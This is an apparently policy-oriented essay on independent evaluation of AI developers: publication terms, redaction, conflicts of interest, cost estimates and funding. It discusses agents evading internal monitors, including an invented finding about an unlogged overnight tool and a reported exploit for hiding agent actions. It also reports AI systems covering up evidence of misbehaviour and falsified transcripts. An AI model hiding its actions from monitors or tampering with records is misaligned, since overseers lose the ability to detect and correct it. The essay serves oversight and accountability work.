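Reviewers may soften a report even where the contract lets them publish freely. METR has been unusually open about this. In the study of four developers, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions because it needed good working relationships. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood wrote that they did not want to deter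 developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

Both groups stand by their conclusions. Their reasoning is understandable, since a harsh report would do more harm than good if it ended outside investigations. But readers don't know which sentences this concern changed, so they can't correct for it.

A company can reduce the pressure on a reviewer by committing to several reviews at the start, so that it can't drop the reviewer over a harsh first report. Transluce lacks this protection and may be writing its first report while negotiating the terms of the second assessment.

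### The October negotiations

In September 2026 Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets.

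The report relies mainly on two anonymous sources familiar with the talks. They said that as recently as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control. One of them said that by 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

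Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with chose their own methods and criteria, reached their own conclusions and decided what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked.

OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer pilot's terms had been stricter.

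Anthropic's exception for new firms is a serious weakness, because a firm reviewing Anthropic for the first time is most likely to notice something that familiar reviewers have stopped questioning. The reporting terms for Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, were still unsettled at the time of Reuters' report. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic could approve or reject the first report from its flagship programme. Anthropic could instead teach new reviewers about its models through comments and corrections, without holding a veto.

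### The open letter

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. A common minimum would make that harder. The open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 18 September proposes one, and more than 200 researchers had signed it by October. It has five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Reviewers keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer doesn't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on their findings.
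2. **Several viewpoints.** Companies embed more than one organisation, and let reviewers publish where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. **Openness.** Reviewers can publish their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the board without a filter. The company gets limited time to ask for redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
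4. **No retaliation.** Reviewers have protection against hostile lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
5. **Access.** Reviewers see what the company's own senior risk assessors see.

The condition on openness applies most directly to the publication clauses. It would have ruled out the secrecy about redactions in the summer pilot, and probably the blanket ban in Transluce's agreement. It would not have prevented the dispute over METR's evidence at Anthropic, because intellectual property is on its list of exceptions. The condition on several viewpoints also matters, because when two reviewers publish their disagreement, readers can see which conclusions depend on judgement.

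### AEF-1

The forum also wrote the voluntary standard AEF-1, which has a checklist that prompts reviewers to state the conditions they worked under. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use the standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes several of its clauses on independence and argues that they have large gaps.

| Clause | What it asks for | The gap, according to Bak-Coleman |
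|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the reviewer | A competitor of the developer could have such control |
| 2.4 | The reviewer discloses relevant conflicts of interest | Too lenient about family, friends and colleagues |
| 2.4(3) | The reviewer discloses a competitor's shareholding in it | Disclosure is enough, so the review can go ahead |
| 2.4(5) | The reviewer states whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor | Leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |

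Bak-Coleman's examples are more persuasive than his mocking tone. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. His source is METR's own disclosures, so the reviewers had volunteered more than the checklist required. Disclosure rules in other fields cover a longer period. The journal *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

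Goodfire illustrates the gap about competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November 2026. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists' rules for writing medical guidelines let a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

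Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 can't deal with a reviewer's hope of being invited back. That is largely true of any disclosure form. A form can record that a reviewer wants more work from the company, but nearly every reviewer does. AEF-1 is more useful as a record of terms, because readers can use it to compare reviews and ask why one company allowed something that another refused.

### Delayed publication

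Audit regulation offers a way to keep a dangerous finding secret temporarily. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB, allows each inspection report to have a public and a private part.

The public part describes faults in particular audits without naming the audited companies. The private part contains criticisms of the firm's system for controlling the quality of its work. The board publishes these criticisms only if the firm fails to fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the date of the report. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, receives the full report either way.

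The board has carried out this threat, but slowly. In October 2011 it published its private criticisms of Deloitte, one of the four largest firms, from a report dated May 2008.

An AI agreement could treat weaknesses in monitors or safeguards in the same way. The company would have a set period to fix the fault, and the reviewers would decide whether the fix had worked. A company's own statement, such as the one OpenAI gave after the summer pilot, wouldn't be enough.

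Twelve months is too long to wait before publishing when companies release new models every few months. Security researchers often give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it, which would be a better starting point. Publishing an unfixed flaw in full could help attackers, so at the deadline the reviewers might disclose only the type of weakness and how serious it is, and send the technical details to a government institute.

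The American system never makes public the problems that firms have fixed, so the public can't distinguish a firm that repaired twenty serious faults from one that had none. An AI version should avoid this by having reviewers publish the number and seriousness of the faults from the start. Private reviewers also need a written right to publish, in a clause that still applies after the review ends, because they have only a contract and not the audit board's legal powers.

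### One finding, redacted well and badly

Suppose a reviewer tests the system that watches a company's internal agents, and writes this invented finding:

> In June we staged 120 harmful actions by agents inside the company, and the monitor flagged 78. Of the 40 that went through Kestrel, a tool for running jobs overnight, the monitor flagged only four, because it does not record Kestrel's commands. An engineer told us the team had known this since March. The company says in its risk report that its monitors reliably detect such actions, which is false.

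The company has a good reason to hide the name of the tool and the cause of the failure, since a spy or a misbehaving agent could use them. Under weak terms, its lawyers might get the reviewer to accept this:

> In June we tested the company's monitoring of its agents. It performed well in most settings. We suggested improvements, which the company is making.

A reader learns little except that a test took place. The same words could describe a monitor that caught 119 of the 120 actions. Nothing indicates that the reviewer removed a number or that the result contradicts the company's risk report.

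A subtler bad version removes everything about Kestrel on security grounds and keeps the rest:

> We staged 80 harmful actions by agents inside the company. The monitor flagged 74.

Each deletion looks defensible, and both figures are correct. But the cuts have raised the detection rate the reader sees from 65 per cent to 92.5 per cent, and a reader would reasonably conclude that the risk report was about right. Reviewers should therefore check the meaning of the whole passage after the cuts and be free to withdraw it if it misleads.

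A good version protects the same two secrets:

> In June we staged 120 harmful actions by agents inside the company, and the monitor flagged 78. Most of the 42 it missed went through one internal tool. The company's risk report says its monitors reliably detect such actions, and we consider that false. For security reasons, the company asked us to remove the tool's name and the cause of the failure. Neither omission affects our conclusion. We asked when the company learned of the gap, and it declined to confirm a date. The board's safety committee has our full report. If we can't confirm a fix by 30 September, we will publish the type of weakness involved.

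Readers can conclude that the monitor missed about a third of the staged actions, that the failures were concentrated in one place, and that the company's public claim was wrong. They also know what the company removed and when to expect more. The refusal to confirm a date may look suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the company ignored the problem for months. Outsiders can't check the cause or tell whether other companies have the same gap.

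The company might still object that an attacker could use the exact score to estimate the odds of escaping notice. The reviewer could instead write that the monitor missed between a quarter and a half of the actions, which would still contradict the word "reliably".

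## Finding and paying for qualified reviewers

METR, the best-known review organisation, now has more money than it can easily spend on reviews. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. In late 2025, METR (2025) wrote that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million the following year. The commitments are nearly five times that combined $15 million, though some may cover later years.

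METR's staff has grown much more slowly. It had about 30 people in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* puts the figure at around 35. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, has said the organisation is short of talent rather than money.

### How few people can do the work

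METR's website names 25 technical staff besides its leaders, and many of them do research rather than reviews. Apollo Research is also stretched. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that Apollo had three people in its new San Francisco office and aimed to have ten or more by the end of the year. It also reports that testing current models had become a second priority, behind research into whether future models will scheme. Six months later, Apollo agreed to place six people inside OpenAI.

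Most qualified reviewers have links to the companies. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and Barnes worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably encountered the developers during their careers. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with other company staff.

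Organisations also recruit from one another, which doesn't add reviewers to the field. Ryan Greenblatt investigated the Hugging Face break-in for Redwood Research in August and is now on METR's staff list, so he may have changed employers.

Demand for qualified reviewers is rising faster than supply, partly because of the White House accord and the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. The Illinois law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

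The rules that protect developers' secrets further reduce the number of people available. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic has given six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools. That is about a quarter of METR's listed technical staff. Reviewers may not work at two developers at once, so METR would need 30 people to send six to each of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

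Some of the 25 would also be unable to go. Suppose, for illustration, that a third can't spend four months at a developer's offices because of family, travel or other work, and that a friendship, former job or investment rules out a quarter of the rest. Twelve people would remain, enough for two teams of six. If the work also required a security clearance, a new applicant might wait eight months.

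### What one review costs

Neither Apollo nor OpenAI has published the cost of their pilot, but staff time allows a rough estimate. Apollo's six people will put in 24 person-months, and the two researchers from METR and Redwood Research put in six person-weeks during the summer pilot.

The estimate uses these figures:

- **Pay.** METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job advertisement, offered $285,548 to $503,116 a year. Another, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, gave $250,000 to $450,000. The estimate assumes that all three organisations pay the higher range, although Apollo's London staff may earn less.
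- **Overheads.** An assumed 30 per cent on top of pay covers payroll taxes, health insurance, pensions and office costs. METR matches pension contributions of up to 8 per cent of salary.
- **Escorts.** The developer assigns one or two full-time employees, at an assumed $150,000 a year each.
- **Devices.** Each reviewer gets a secured laptop, at an assumed $4,000.
- **Engineers' time.** The developer's engineers answer questions and extract data. The assumption is half of one engineer's time at the low end and two full-time engineers at the high end, each costing $600,000 a year.
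- **Legal review.** Lawyers negotiate the agreement and check the report, at an assumed $1,000 an hour. The estimate allows 100 to 300 hours for Apollo's review and 40 to 100 for the pilot.
- **Computing.** The three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in valued their free use of OpenAI's models at about $400,000. The low figure assumes that Apollo's whole team uses the same amount over four months. The high figure assumes that each reviewer uses as much per day as the investigators did during their six days on site, about $22,000.

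| Item | Apollo at OpenAI (24 person-months) | Summer pilot (six person-weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' pay and overheads | $740,000–$1,310,000 | $43,000–$75,000 |
| Escorts | $50,000–$100,000 | $9,000–$17,000 |
| Devices | $24,000 | $8,000 |
| Engineers' time | $100,000–$400,000 | $17,000–$69,000 |
| Legal review | $100,000–$300,000 | $40,000–$100,000 |
| Total before computing | $1.0 million–$2.1 million | $117,000–$270,000 |
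| Computing | $0.4 million–$11.6 million | $23,000–$670,000 |
| Total | $1.4 million–$13.7 million | $140,000–$940,000 |

Excluding computing costs, reviewers' pay makes up 60 to 75 per cent of the larger review's total cost. The total is also consistent with the very loose guess in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a review at its second level of assurance would cost $1 million or more.

Computing could easily cost more than everything else. If Apollo's team used OpenAI's models at just over a tenth of the investigators' daily rate, the computing would be worth more than even the most expensive team's pay. The top figure is probably far too high, because the investigators had to review about 1,300 very long transcripts in a few days. If they calculated the $400,000 using customer prices, the models would also cost OpenAI less to run than that figure suggests. But Apollo has a lot of training data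 to search, so the low figure may be too low.

In the short pilot, lawyers cost about as much as the reviewers. An agreement takes many hours to negotiate even if the work lasts only three weeks, so short reviews benefit most from a standard contract. The pilot still looks like good value. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers found an exploit agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

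The table leaves out the reviewers' own security, which costs more as they hold more secrets. METR reported two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The estimate supports Barnes's point about talent. Even at the top salary, $71 million would cover staff salaries for 54 reviews the size of Apollo's. Those reviews would take all 25 of METR's listed technical staff more than four years.

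### Who should pay

A reviewer's independence depends partly on who could stop its income after an unwelcome report.

| Who pays | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Anthropic pays Accenture | Funding can grow with demand | The reviewer may want to keep the client |
| The reviewer's donors | METR | The developer can't cut off the salaries | Donors may have interests of their own, or lose interest |
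| A pooled fund | Philanthropic funds that support METR | No single payer chooses the reviewer | Contributors can leave |
| A levy on developers | None for AI reviews | Developers can't opt out | It needs a law |
| The state | UK and US institutes | Public money and, for some bodies, legal powers | Governments' priorities change |

Accenture's work at Anthropic shows the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their reviewers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, so a harsh report could cost Accenture more than the fee for the review. When NPR asked about the conflict, Accenture pointed to press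 releases that didn't address it, and Anthropic didn't reply.

Anthropic accepts that standards for funding, access and reporting are unsettled, and it has discussed pilots that non-profits would pay for themselves. OpenAI has offered to pay reviewers regardless of their findings, which protects their fee for the current review but not their chance of being hired again.

Anthropic's treatment of METR is the best evidence that developers will accept reviewers they don't pay. METR takes no money from AI companies, and UA.News reports that it is the only evaluator so far in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Anthropic also gave up the right to block METR's reports, although it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors regulators permanently station in the largest banks. That comparison is too favorable to Anthropic,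 because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

Refusing cash doesn't make a reviewer fully independent. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models, and free use of companies' products, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". OpenAI is providing the tools and computing for Apollo's tests, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. If computing is the largest expense in a review, a reviewer that turns down a fee may still accept the developer's most valuable contribution. Paying for the computing would be very expensive for a non-profit. At the high estimate, METR's $71 million would cover only five reviews the size of Apollo's.

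Donors can have conflicts of interest too. METR can't accept donations from employees of leading AI companies, but a donor may own shares in one. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises a claim by Substack writer Kevin Bass that METR ultimately relies on Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder with an Anthropic stake. Protos did not verify the claim. Moskovitz says that his foundation holds all the shares and that he does not personally benefit from them.

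Bass's theory is hard to test because he suggests that Anthropic's investors gain both from alarming stories about AI and from favourable safety reviews, so almost any METR finding would fit it. METR could still address the reasonable part of his concern by asking its largest donors to disclose their holdings in AI developers and publishing the answers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A levy would suit such a law because the state could collect money from developers and let an independent body choose the reviewers. If the levy were 0.1 per cent of revenue, a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold would pay $500,000 a year, which is less than one deep review costs. A company with revenue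 of $20 billion would pay $20 million, enough for several.

Until there is a law, developers could pay into a shared fund for several years at a time and let its board assign the reviewers. They could also promise each review a fixed computing allowance at the start. They would still supply the computing, but couldn't reduce it when the reviewers' questions became awkward.

### Making scarce reviewers go further

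Shared software saves reviewers from each building the same tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of tests, and that at least one government unit uses it. Transluce says developers have used its tools to align models such as Claude 4.

People who use the same tool miss the same problems. If a developer has already used a tool to find and remove bad behaviour, a reviewer running the same tool on the finished model will probably find little. Reviewers can share the software that runs tests and stores results, but they should write some of the tests themselves and keep them private.

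Standard access terms would save lawyers' time, which matters most for short reviews. If a standard contract had halved the legal hours, the summer pilot would have cost about 18 per cent less, excluding computing. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms for a different reason, to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. The terms could also require companies to give reviewers more notice. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. An organisation with 30 people can't keep a team free in case a request comes.

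Accreditation might bring in more reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements, and a non-profit body, modelled on the US audit regulator, that could withdraw accreditation. If developers accepted the same background check, a reviewer would need to pass it only once. A biologist could also qualify to check biological claims without knowing how to attack a monitoring system. But accreditation doesn't train anyone, and a weak standard would help large consultancies sell reviews they aren't qualified to do. An expensive process would exclude small specialist groups.

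Review organisations can also combine their staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests subcontracting and consortia, so that one organisation could hold the contract and manage security while specialists join for a few weeks. Anthropic's tiers already separate narrow reviews from deep ones, and SecureBio does narrow reviews in the lowest tier. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish these reviews. That requirement saves nobody any time and should not be a condition of a narrower scope.

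Reviewers can check many claims without working inside the company. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who see a great deal, with a larger group of outside auditors, who are more independent but have less access. Universities and small firms could test claims about a model's answers remotely, leaving the few people with deep access to examine training records and monitoring systems.

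AI agents save the most time, and no realistic amount of hiring could have replaced them in the Hugging Face investigation. But according to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators also reported that the agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers.

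If reviewers checked everything by hand, using agents would save no time. A million-token transcript takes about 50 hours to read, so reading 100 in full would take 5,000 hours, more than the roughly 4,200 working hours Apollo's whole team has for its review at OpenAI. Reviewers should therefore require the agents to cite the exact passage behind each finding, which a person can check in minutes.

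That catches false findings but not missed ones. To estimate how much the agents miss, reviewers can plant transcripts of staged misbehaviour among the real ones. If the agents flag 45 of 50, they are missing about one in ten of that kind. The result is little help in estimating how often they miss kinds of misbehaviour the reviewers didn't think to stage.

The transcripts may also be false, as some were in the Hugging Face break-in. In October, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and argued that developers should treat the tools that record this evidence as critical security systems. A reading agent that relies on a false transcript will repeat its false claims, so reviewers should compare a sample of transcripts with system logs that the model couldn't edit.
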